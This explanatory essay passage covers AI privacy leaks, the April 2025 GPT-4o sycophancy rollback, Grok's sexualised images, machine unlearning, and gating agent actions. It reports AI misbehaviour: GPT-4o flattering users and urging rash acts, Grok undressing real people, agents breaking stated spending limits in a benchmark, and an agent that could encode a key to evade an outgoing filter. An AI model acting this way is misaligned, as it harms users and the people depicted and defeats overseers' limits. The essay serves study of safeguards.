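When a customer database leaks, the company can list what got out because the data is stored in fields. OpenAI, for example, could tell its subscribers which card details were at risk. But chat logs are free text, so to find out whether 144,000 of them include health details, somebody has to read them or have software do it, which further intrudes on the people who wrote them.

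People also give a chatbot context that they wouldn't type into a search engine. A search for "redundancy pay" reveals little, but someone asking an AI model for advice may paste in their contract, describe a dispute with a named manager, and mention a diagnosis that the manager doesn't know about. Each of these details might be harmless alone, but together they identify the person and show what they could lose. Much of this information is about people who never used the service, such as the manager.

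AI agents collect even more, because they read files and inboxes as they work and may save what they find in logs or in a memory for later tasks. The agent at PocketOS found a powerful token in a file unrelated to its job. If an agent's logs record the full contents of every file it opens, a leak of those logs exposes every password and letter in those files.

### Keeping less data to lose

Storing chats for less time reduces how much a single leak can expose. Suppose a service receives 10,000 chats a day and an intruder has access for ten days. If the service keeps chats for a year, the intruder can read 3.75 million, including the 100,000 that arrive during the intrusion. Keeping chats for 30 days reduces the total to 400,000. With no retention, the intruder could still read the 100,000 new chats as they arrive. Retention limits therefore help most against leaks of old data and least against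 an intruder with ongoing access to the provider's systems. They also depend on the provider keeping its promise, and Dragos's canaries showed that some companies had broken theirs.

Less logging would have helped DeepSeek most. Engineers need to know that a request failed and how long it took, but they seldom need the user's words, and a service can mask anything that looks like a key before writing the log entry. A service still needs good access logs after a breach, but these can show that a certain account opened a certain chat at 14:05 without including anything from the chat. Access logs should be kept longer than the chats themselves, and where an intruder can't erase them.

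Separating customers' data would have prevented the ChatGPT fault from showing one person's details to another. OpenAI has since added a check that data from the cache belongs to the user who requested it. A stricter form of separation gives each business customer its own storage and encryption key. This costs more, but a mistake then exposes only one customer's data. If Microsoft's researchers had put the public models in a separate storage account, as Wiz recommends, the faulty link would not have exposed anything private.

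Restricting a credential's permissions and lifetime limits what someone can do with it if it leaks. Microsoft advises giving a storage link access to as few files as possible, making it read-only if that is enough, and setting it to expire within an hour. Its researchers followed none of this advice with their link. An hour may be too short for a public download, but files meant for everyone don't need a secret link.

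Shorter retention is probably the best of these four measures for most AI services to start with, because it reduces the loss from mistakes nobody has thought of. The other three depend more on engineers getting every link and log setting right. Retention rules have to cover backups and debugging logs, and they can't remove personal data that a model has already learned from the chats.

### When a court forbids deletion

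A court can also stop a company from deleting data. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Know Your Secrets* (2026) lists legal proceedings among the ways other people can obtain someone's chats. In May 2025, a US court hearing the New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI normally erased a chat within 30 days of a user deleting it, but under the order it had to keep many of these chats, and it had to continue preserving new ones until that September.

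The newspaper wanted to show that ChatGPT reproduced its articles, and deleting chats could have destroyed the evidence. But almost none of the users were parties to the case, and some had deleted their chats because the contents were private. The GDPR's right to erasure has an exception for data that a company needs for legal claims, but it is much less clear whether that exception could justify keeping millions of people's deleted chats, nearly all of which were irrelevant to the dispute.

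A court can reduce the conflict by asking for a random sample of chats with names removed, which may be enough to estimate how often a model copies articles. If the court requires all the chats, the company can move them to separate storage that only a few named people can open, and delete them as soon as the order allows. The order against OpenAI didn't affect API customers with zero-retention agreements, because the company had stored none of their chats.

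## Reverting an AI model after people have used it

Leaked chats harm people because strangers read them, but a chat can also harm the person who had it if they act on a bad answer. A company that discovers its model has been giving bad answers can revert it, as with any faulty release. It can change the model's weights (the numbers learned in training), the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before each conversation), the filters (separate programs that block certain requests or replies), or any combination of these.

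Reverting any of these affects only future answers. If a user has already stopped taking a medicine on the model's advice, posted an image it made or shipped code it wrote, the rollback does not undo that. Old answers can also affect new ones, because a chatbot reads the earlier conversation before it replies. If someone returns to last week's chat, the restored model still reads the faulty replies and may continue in the same way.

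### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the update also fuelled anger, reinforced negative emotions and urged people to act on impulse.

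The fault came from training. OpenAI has the model write replies, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring replies become more likely. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer a reply because it agrees with them, so the new signal probably rewarded agreement. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting flattery. Its shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the fault to too much focus on short-term feedback.

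None of the tests that OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Its safety tests mostly checked whether the model would help malicious users, and the people at risk here weren't malicious. OpenAI also tried the update on a small number of users, much as Google sends a little traffic to a canary, and those users seemed to like it. But people tend to like flattery, so this fault could make the trial's results look better. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI relied on the test and trial results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

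The release reached all users on Friday, April 25. OpenAI watched user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which was the quickest way to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, but neither account includes an estimate of how many of them received replies from the faulty version.

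OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to block a release over problems such as deception or a flawed personality, even when the trial results look good, and planned to let volunteers try some updates early. It had not announced the April update because it expected the change to be subtle. It promised to announce even small updates in future, along with their known limitations.

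Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post named after OpenAI's, compares the second account to a good outage postmortem. The comparison is fair, but an outage postmortem can concentrate on preventing a repeat because the service is working again and usually nobody needs further help. Some ChatGPT users may still have been acting on what the withdrawn version told them, and neither account mentions contacting them.

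### Documented replies and alleged harm

There is good evidence of what the updated model would write. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, which it supplied. That test shows that the model was dangerous, but not that the reply hurt anyone, because the user was pretending. OpenAI's accounts also describe bad replies but don't identify anyone who was harmed.

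The claims of serious harm are mostly in lawsuits. In February 2026, a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about harming themselves. Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs, describes the cases in its *Case Update* as arising from GPT-4o. GPT-4o covers far more than the April version, which was in use for less than a week. A plaintiff who wanted to blame that version in particular would need chats from those few days.

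The cases are still at an early stage. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes four more private suits, which Tech Justice Law and its partners filed in October and expect to join the same proceeding. Eight states sued on the same day, mainly over OpenAI's claims that its products were safe, and Florida had sued in June. The families' cases were still unresolved on December 1, 2026, when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, so it remains an allegation that ChatGPT's replies contributed to these deaths.

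### Grok's images of real people

ChatGPT's flattery mostly stayed in private chats, but Grok posted its output publicly on the social network X. In late December 2025, users began asking Grok's X account to undress women and children in real photos, and it posted the results. Requests surged on December 31, after Elon Musk, who controls X and xAI, shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine.

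Estimates of how many were sexualised differ, partly because researchers counted different things. Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find women in 525,000 of the images and another to judge whether the images were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which studies online abuse, took a random sample of 20,000 images and put the share at 65%, or about three million images. It also counted men and children, and included anyone in underwear or swimwear. Its total is not a count of victims, because it included images whether or not the person was real or had agreed to them. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2025) examined another 20,000 images, mostly from before the surge, and found people in minimal clothing in 53% of them.

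The CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated a total of more than 23,000. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) gives this estimate as a minimum. But with so few such images in the sample, chance alone could put the true figure between roughly 19,000 and 28,000, and the software that sorted the images may also have made mistakes.

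On January 3, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quoted a post from Grok promising an urgent fix. A chatbot can write such a promise even if no one at the company has decided to keep it. X limited image generation to paying users on January 8 or 9 (reports differ). On January 14, it announced that Grok's account would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. At first the restriction didn't apply to Grok's own app and website, and even on X the chatbot still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

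The restrictions also did not remove images that Grok had already posted. Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month* reports that 29 of the CCDH's 101 images of children were still public on X on January 15. If the same share of the full estimate remained public, that would be about 6,700 images. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website.

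As with the shared ChatGPT chats, deleting a post doesn't remove other people's copies. Platforms can slow the spread of a known image by computing its digital fingerprint and blocking uploads that match. This works only on platforms that check for matches, and it doesn't remove copies saved on people's phones, so the first few hours matter most.

A single account had posted all the images, so X could have hidden everything Grok posted during the surge and then restored the harmless images. Reviewing 4.4 million images at five seconds each would take about 6,100 hours, so checking them before hiding them would have left many online for weeks. Hiding them all would have annoyed people who had requested harmless images, but they could have waited for X to restore them.

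Regulators have investigated but mostly not reached decisions. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened a case on January 12 (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). In October it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, which include removing it quickly once X knows about it. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In September, Ofcom (2026) also warned platforms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images.

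The European Commission had also not decided its investigation of X when an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in early December. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports under EU law had assessed Grok, and argues that Europe should enforce its existing rules before adding more. Better enforcement might have prevented some of the images, which would have helped the people in them more than a fine will now. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has estimated the legal risks from Grok at more than €460 million, according to Clubic.

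### When the reversal causes harm or keeps the fault

Taking a model away can hurt people too. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu without a transition period. Users lost a model they knew, as they would in a rollback, although here a newer model replaced an older one. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, and others described losing a friend. Within about a day, OpenAI agreed to let paying subscribers use GPT-4o again. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that suddenly removing models people depended on for their work had been a mistake. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it gave about two weeks' notice.

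The protests came from people who chose to post, so they don't show how common this distress was. Withdrawing a sycophantic model is awkward because the users who miss it most may be the ones it was harming. Two weeks' notice is considerate if the replacement only has a different tone, but if the old model is telling people to stop taking their medicine, it means two more weeks of that advice. In that case the company should switch at once and tell users why the chatbot seems different.

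The earlier version may have the same fault. OpenAI described the restored GPT-4o as more balanced, but only relative to the version it had just withdrawn. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the update, but its release tests had never measured it, so the earlier version hadn't been tested for it either. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* argues that the update made things much worse but that ChatGPT had already been reinforcing some people's delusions for a while. It is a commentary on press reports rather than a test of the two versions, but the lawsuits make a similar allegation about GPT-4o in general.

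A team can run its new test on both versions to check whether the earlier one has the same fault. Suppose the withdrawn model endorses a harmful plan in 60 of 200 test conversations and the earlier one does so in 20. Reverting would eliminate two-thirds of these failures and is clearly worth doing. But the earlier model still fails one time in ten, so the team shouldn't call it a known-good version. The model also needs a filter or further training, and the team's tests will miss some faults.

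### Deciding whom to notify, what to correct and what to compensate

After reverting the model, the team has to find out which replies came from the faulty version. This is easy if the service recorded the versions of the model, system prompt and filters with each reply. Like access logs, these labels can be kept longer than the chats. Without these labels, the team has only the dates of the replies. The team can't reliably identify the version from dates during a gradual release, because two people using the service at the same moment may get different versions.

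The company should contact people individually if a model's reply could still cause serious harm and the recipients can act to prevent it. Suppose a faulty model told 2,500 people that they could safely stop a prescribed medicine. Software searches the stored chats and flags 10,000 people, including 2,000 of the 2,500. The company should message all 10,000 because 2,000 of them may be in danger, even though the other 8,000 don't need the warning. It also needs a public notice for the 500 people the search missed.

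Flattery is harder to search for, but OpenAI could have placed a notice in every chat that used the April version, advising people to reconsider any major decision they had discussed there. A clinician should help write such a notice, because someone in the middle of a delusion may react badly when the chatbot that agreed with them suddenly says it was wrong.

| Faulty output | Whom to notify | What to correct | What to compensate |
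|---|---|---|---|
| Encouragement to make a rash decision | Everyone who used the faulty version | Mark the old replies and keep the model from reading them again | Losses that someone can trace to a reply |
| Wrong medical advice | The people who may have received it, directly and quickly | Send the right information and urge them to see a doctor | Treatment costs and lost earnings |
| Code with a security flaw | The developers who accepted it, who may need to warn their own customers | Supply a fix and help them check for break-ins | The cost of the repair and of any breach |
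| Sexualised image of a real person | The person in the image | Remove the image and reposts, block new uploads, and preserve evidence for the police | Help with finding copies, and damages |

In the last row, the person who needs to know may never have used the model. The user who asked Grok for an image already knew about it, but the woman in the photo may not have. X could have identified her in the cases where the photo came from her own post.

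Companies may argue that they have no duty to warn anyone. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI made such an argument in a lawsuit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, saying it could not have known what the attacker planned. Whatever the law requires, the argument for a warning is much stronger when a company has already found a fault than when it would have to predict a user's crime.

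Compensation is simplest when there is a bill, such as a developer's charge for replacing bad code. It is much harder when the model was one influence among several, as OpenAI may argue about the deaths in the San Francisco cases. A company can still pay for counselling or help someone remove images while the cause is in dispute. Its lawyers may worry that plaintiffs will treat such help, or even a notice, as an admission of fault. That risk is real, but if the company says nothing, people may go on following advice that it knows is wrong.

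## Removing training data and recalling released models

OpenAI could undo its GPT-4o update because it still had the previous version. Rollback is harder when the problem is in the training data. Suppose a hospital discovers that it trained every version of its diagnostic model on the records of a patient who never consented. The hospital can easily delete those records from its database, but this won't change the model, and there is no earlier version trained without them to restore.

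### Why the influence of a deleted record remains

During training, software runs the model on a small batch of examples, measures its errors, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce them, and repeats this with the next batch. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) explain in *Machine Unlearning* that each adjustment depends on all the earlier ones, so a record from the first day of training affects every later adjustment.

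The difficulty appears even in a model with a single weight. The weight starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each number in the training data, which are 10, 20 and 30. It goes to 5, then 12.5, then 21.25. Someone then asks the company to remove the 10. The company kept a log, like the ones in Gray's databases, which shows that this record added 5, so it subtracts 5 and gets 16.25. But training on only 20 and 30 would have moved the weight to 10 and then to 20. Subtracting the logged change gives the wrong answer because the two later steps started from a weight that the 10 had already changed.

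A large model has billions of weights and sees its data in random order, so nobody has an efficient way to work out what one record did. Researchers therefore define success by comparison with retraining. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, call the full training data *D* and the part to remove the forget set, *F*. Training is random, so two runs on the same data produce different weights, and the comparison has to be between the range of models that each procedure could produce. In exact unlearning the two ranges are identical. In approximate unlearning they differ by no more than a chosen tolerance, τ:

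distance(unlearned models, models retrained on *D* without *F*) ≤ τ

Yoon and colleagues' definition sets a demanding standard. Suppose a company trains a model on another firm's worked mathematics solutions without permission, then stops the model from repeating them. The model may still be better at mathematics because of those solutions. Under the definition, it can keep the extra skill only if a model retrained without the solutions would have had it too.

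### Retraining all of the model, or part of it

Retraining from scratch without the record automatically meets the definition, provided the company has found every copy of the record. But it is slow and expensive, and for a large model the next deletion request may well arrive before retraining finishes.

Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a cheaper arrangement called SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. It works like this:

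1. Divide the training data into shards, with each record in only one of them.
2. Train a separate model on each shard and share nothing between the models.
3. Within a shard, add the data one slice at a time, saving the weights before each new slice.
4. To make a prediction, ask all the models and take the most common answer.
5. To remove a record, go back to the weights saved before its slice and retrain that one model from there, without the record.

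The saved weights serve as recovery points. Suppose a company has a million records in ten shards of 100,000, and each shard has four slices of 25,000. A shard's model trains on the first 25,000 records, then on 50,000, then 75,000, then all 100,000. It therefore processes 250,000 records, counting repeats, and the ten models together process 2.5 million. The cost of removing one record depends on its slice:

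| Slice containing the record | Records to process again | Share of the full training cost |
|---|---|---|
| First | 250,000 | 10% |
| Second | 225,000 | 9% |
| Third | 175,000 | 7% |
| Fourth | 100,000 | 4% |

The average is 187,500, or 7.5% of the computation needed to retrain everything. Most of the saving comes from the shards. With *R* slices, a removal takes on average 2/3 + 1/(3*R*) of a shard's training, so slicing can't save more than a third of that training.

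The saving shrinks when a company handles many requests together, because the data to be removed is spread across more shards. With *S* shards and *K* random requests, the expected share of the data in affected shards is 1 − (1 − 1/*S*)^*K*. In the example, ten requests would affect 65% of the data and thirty would affect 96%, so with thirty the company might as well retrain everything.

Bourtoule and colleagues tested SISA with 20 shards and 50 slices. Retraining was 4.63 times faster on a set of shopping records and 2.45 times faster on photos of house numbers, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photos in 1,000 categories, retraining was only 1.36 times faster and accuracy fell by 19.45 points, because each model had too few examples of each category. Starting from a model already trained on public images greatly reduces the loss of accuracy,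 but then SISA can remove only the data added afterwards.

SISA has to be in place before training begins, so it can't help the hospital with the model it already has. It also suits classifiers, which can vote on a label, better than chatbots. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) develops it further for image recognition. If a language model were split twenty ways, each part would learn from only a twentieth of the text, and the company would have to run all twenty to produce an answer.

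### Adjusting a finished model

Most research on language models therefore starts from the existing model and trains it a little more. Ordinary training makes the text in the training data more probable. Gradient ascent, one of the simplest unlearning methods, makes the text in the forget set less probable. Used alone, it can ruin a model. Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, applied it to Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, and the score for what the model should have kept fell to zero along with the score for what it should have lost. Researchers usually add a second term that penalises damage to the rest:

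total loss = forgetting loss + λ × retaining loss

A larger λ better protects the model's other abilities but makes it forget less. This kind of adjustment takes far less computation than retraining, but in general it does not guarantee that the result resembles a retrained model.

Yoon and colleagues argue that much of what researchers call unlearning should have another name, such as suppression, editing or refusal. In a common test, the model answers questions about the forget set and wrong answers count as success, so a model that refuses every question gets a perfect score. A properly retrained model might score lower, because it could have learned some of the answers from other sources.

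### When forgotten material returns

One way to tell suppression from removal is to train the model a little more and see what comes back. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, did this with Yi-6B, an open model with six billion weights. They made it forget a collection of research abstracts and computer code in a series of requests, then briefly trained it again. The table gives its accuracy on the material to forget and on the material to keep:

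| Method | Material | Original | After unlearning | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, moderate settings | Forget | 78.9% | 9.1% | 80.0% |
| | Keep | 65.5% | 6.2% | 65.0% |
| Gradient ascent, aggressive settings | Forget | 78.9% | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| | Keep | 65.5% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| A method that changes only selected weights | Forget | 78.9% | 37.8% | 46.9% |
| | Keep | 65.5% | 55.9% | 58.3% |

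With moderate settings, the model seemed to have lost nearly all the targeted material, but brief training restored it all. Aggressive settings removed the material permanently but also permanently damaged the rest of the model. The third method came closest to what a company would want, since most of the forgetting lasted and there was less damage to other material.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to gradient ascent. In its two tests, the model was trained further on the forgotten material and could relearn it, whereas the third method's test used only material the model was meant to keep. But *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that forgotten content can return even when the new training data contains none of it. A customer who adapts an unlearned model to an ordinary job could therefore accidentally restore the content.

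Compression can have a similar effect. Companies often store each weight with fewer bits (quantization) so that a model runs on cheaper hardware. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested unlearning methods designed to protect a model's other abilities. They found that models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, and 83% after compression to four bits. They attribute this to rounding. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.32 to 0.33. If the four-bit model stores weights in steps of 0.1, both values become 0.3 and the change disappears. With eight bits the steps are 16 times smaller, so the two values usually stay distinct.

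Abitante and colleagues' 2026 results for the standard methods don't confirm this, although they introduce their experiments as confirmation. They compared six methods on two collections, news articles and the Harry Potter books. Four-bit compression raised the score for forgotten knowledge in only three of the 12 comparisons, and by 1.4 points at most. In one case, unlearning had cut the model's word-for-word recall of the books from 99.7 to zero, and it stayed at zero after compression. Several of the other methods had removed so little knowledge that there was hardly anything to recover. The amount of knowledge that returns probably depends on how far the unlearning moved the weights, which varies with the settings.

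Newer methods try to make changes that survive rounding. With the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), four-bit compression raised the model's score on the news articles it was meant to forget by 9.4 points, to 28.8, but lowered its score on the books. *KUDA* (2026) found no consistent recovery of forgotten knowledge at either four or eight bits. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports a substantial improvement from altering only about 0.1% of the weights. The compression problem looks solvable, and a developer can check for it before release by compressing the model and repeating the tests. Further training is harder to guard against because nobody can test every dataset a later user might choose.

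### The case for unlearning

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on English and Korean text, and a second one, the oracle, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle until the two gave almost identical outputs. When they taught Korean to both, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the oracle did. It had kept something that its outputs no longer revealed, so even a perfect score on a question-and-answer test can't prove that the knowledge is gone.

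A model that started from random weights and copied the oracle, however, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. Lee and colleagues therefore suppressed the Korean in a bilingual model with an ordinary unlearning method, then used distillation, which means training a fresh model to imitate the result. The fresh model learned the English but not most of the hidden Korean. In a version that needed less computing, they partly scrambled the suppressed model's weights, then trained the scrambled model to imitate the suppressed one. At its strongest setting, this version resisted relearning as well as retraining on perfectly filtered data did, with 60% to 80% of the computing.

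That saves a modest amount of computing, but it saves more labelling, since the method needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, while filtering means checking all of it. This matters if a developer wants to remove a broad ability, such as knowledge useful for making weapons, but less to the hospital, which already knows which records to delete. The main tests used models with 100 million weights, so the result may not carry over to much larger ones. Still, many developers already distil their models to make cheaper versions, and could add an unlearning step first.

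Methods that only suppress data can also be useful in practice. If a hosted chatbot is giving out someone's home address and a retrained model is months away, an adjustment that stops it today is worth making. Users of a hosted model can't compress its weights, and the company decides who may train it further. But the company should tell the person that it has blocked the address, not that it has removed it from the model.

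### Orders to delete whole models

A regulator can order a company to delete a model, which avoids the question of whether unlearning worked. The law firm Mintz (2024) traces this remedy to a settlement over data illegally collected from Facebook users, in which the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required the deletion of any algorithms derived even partly from the data.

In a January 2021 facial recognition case, the FTC gave Everalbum, which made a photo storage app, 90 days to destroy any model developed "in whole or in part" with improperly obtained data. The FTC had found that the company deceived customers about how it collected and used their data (Higgins, 2021, *FTC Orders AI Company to Delete its Model*). A year later the company, by then called Paravision, reported to the FTC that it had destroyed the models.

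The words "in part" require a company to trace which data went into which model, and which later models it built from those. It also has to destroy the backups, which a careful operations team protects from mistaken deletion. The FTC then depends largely on the company's own report.

In 2014, the dating site OkCupid gave users' photos and demographic data to Clarifai, a facial recognition company in which some OkCupid executives had invested. OkCupid and its owner, Match Group, settled an FTC complaint in March 2026 by promising not to misrepresent their privacy practices. The FTC hadn't accused Clarifai of wrongdoing. Clarifai certified on April 7 that it had deleted three million photos, and told a congresswoman's office on April 16 that it had also deleted the models trained on them, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). The company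 didn't tell Reuters how many models it had deleted or how long they had been in use, which could have been most of the 12 years since it received the photos.

On the day of the settlement, FTC commissioner Mark Meador said that people see deleting data and algorithms as "the more extreme measures", but that all options remained open. Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies* takes this as a sign that the agency may use the remedy less. A private settlement in 2025 also didn't require Anthropic to delete any model. The company agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion and destroy its pirated copies of their books.

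### Weights that anyone can copy

These remedies work only if the developer still controls the model. Weights are files, and anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's knowledge. Meta announced a family of language models called LLaMA on February 24, 2023, and shared the weights with researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people had already downloaded them and were passing them on.

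Within ten days of the LLaMA leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov had published software that ran a compressed version of the model on a laptop, and researchers at Stanford had trained the smallest version to follow instructions for less than $600. A developer who publishes a model after unlearning should therefore expect people to compress it and train it further almost immediately. Those two changes are the most likely to bring back the unlearned material.

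Officially released models spread even faster. DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model on January 20, 2025. About a week later, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, counted more than 500 modified versions with 2.5 million downloads in total. Each version is a separate set of files, so a correction from DeepSeek would not change any of them.

Taking a model off its official page makes new users less likely to find it, breaks programs that download it automatically, and may alert people who already have it that something is wrong. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers withdrew WizardLM-2 within about a day of its release because they had forgotten to test it for toxic output, but other people had already saved it and soon put it back online. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025), concludes that once weights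 are public there is "no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies".

The developer can still publish a corrected version, explain the fault, and ask sites that host copies to label or remove them. These steps help people who want a safe model, but anyone who has a copy of the faulty one can keep it, so the release cannot be undone.

### Is open release worth its permanence?

Open weights have benefits. Few organisations can afford to train a large model, so publishing one lets many others study it, adapt it and find its flaws. The experiments by Xu, Zhang and Abitante and their colleagues were possible because they could retrain and compress the models themselves. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone. Permanence is also an advantage to some users. People who lost GPT-4o when OpenAI withdrew it could have kept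 an open model for as long as they liked.

The disagreement is mostly about how much more harm people could do with a released model than they already can. If similar models are already public, one more probably adds little. O'Brien and colleagues put open models only six to twelve months behind the leading closed ones, so supporters of open release can argue that keeping a model closed merely delays the harm. But the delay gives developers time to see how people misuse a closed model before anyone publishes an equally capable open one, which is valuable if the possible harm is severe.

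Staged release tries to use such a delay. In 2019 OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes, from the smallest in February to the full 1.5 billion weights in November. It looked for misuse between releases and reported no strong evidence of it. The approach resembles a canary release, but OpenAI could not have recalled the smaller versions, only held back the larger ones. A small model may also be too weak to reveal what a larger one could do. Two graduate students published their own replication of the largest GPT-2 in August, three months before OpenAI released it.

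A safer first stage is to keep the weights on the developer's servers and let people use the model from there. In LLaMA's first stage, Meta gave the weights to every approved researcher, so any one of them could end the trial by leaking them.

Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that there is less to unlearn. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights after filtering out text related to biological weapons. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training and did not measurably harm the models' other abilities. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject, whereas a few hundred steps or fewer can undo most safeguards added after training. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for instance through a search tool.

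## Holding actions back until they are checked

A developer can't recall published weights, so any check has to come before the release. The same goes for smaller actions such as payments and emails. Staging an action means preparing it but holding it until a person or a program has checked it. (The staging environments at GitLab and PocketOS were something else, separate systems for testing.)

### The output commit problem

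Computer crashes were the first reason engineers had to hold actions back. Suppose a bank's computer saves its state every ten minutes. At 10:04 it tells a cash machine to pay out $100, and at 10:05 it crashes. It restarts from the state it saved at 10:00, which has no record of the withdrawal, even though the customer already has the money.

*A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) calls this the output commit problem. A system can't rely on a printer or a cash machine to roll back with it, so before it sends anything out, it must make sure that it can recover the state it was in when it sent the message, whatever fails afterwards. In the example, the computer has to record the withdrawal on storage that survives a crash before it signals the cash machine.

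Saving the whole state before every message is slow. Many systems instead log each unpredictable event, such as an incoming request, and after a crash they replay the log from the last saved state. This works if the program always does the same thing given the same events. An AI agent may not, so its log would also need each of the model's replies.

Solving the output commit problem guarantees only that the system will have a record of what it sent. If the bank pays the wrong customer, the system will record the payment without preventing it. But the system already has to pause before sending, and an operator can use that pause to check whether the action is right.

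### Delays, soft limits and spending caps

The simplest way to use the pause is to make it longer, as the car-rental company did with its ten-minute email queue and Railway does with its 48-hour delay on deletions. But nobody will check every outgoing email before the delay ends.

A soft limit lets ordinary actions through and holds unusual ones for review. For example, an agent might be free to delete up to 20 files but have to ask before deleting more. A spending cap limits the total spent. An agent that must ask before any purchase over $100 can still make fifty purchases of $99, but a cap of $500 a day would block the sixth. Knight had no such automatic limit on its total exposure.

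The cap has to be in the payment software, because an agent may ignore a cap that is only in its instructions. In *SEAM*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave agents booking tasks with a budget or similar limit, such as no tour above £250. When the limit appeared only on a web page, the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash broke it in 100% of runs, or 92.6% when it reasoned in writing before acting. When the user stated the limit directly, the model still broke it in 61% of runs without written reasoning and 38.5% with it.

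### Checking a whole task with Cordon

Limits on single actions can miss harm that comes from a combination of them. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, describe software that sits between an agent and its tools and treats the whole task as one transaction, much as Gray's databases did with a transfer between accounts. It works like this:

1. When the agent changes or deletes a file, Cordon makes the change in a shadow copy. The agent sees its own changes, but nobody else does.
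2. When the agent sends a message or a request to an outside service, Cordon puts it in an outbox.
3. As the agent works, Cordon records which results it derived from which earlier ones.
4. At the end, Cordon checks the file changes, the outbox and this record together against the user's request, the agent's permissions and the operator's rules.
5. If everything passes, Cordon applies the changes to the real files and releases the outbox. Otherwise it discards both. It can also hold an action until a person approves it.

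Suppose an agent investigating an outage reads a log that contains an access key. It summarises the log, writes a note on how to fix the fault, and drafts a message for the engineers' Slack channel. Each step is normal, but the message may expose the key to everyone in the channel.

A filter that scans outgoing messages would catch the key if it appeared exactly as in the log, but could miss it if the agent had encoded it or split it up. Cordon tracks the data from the log to the summary to the message, and blocks the message, whatever its wording, if the channel isn't approved for secrets. This can block a summary of a log that contains a key even if the summary doesn't repeat any of the key, so a team that logs keys carelessly might find many harmless summaries blocked.

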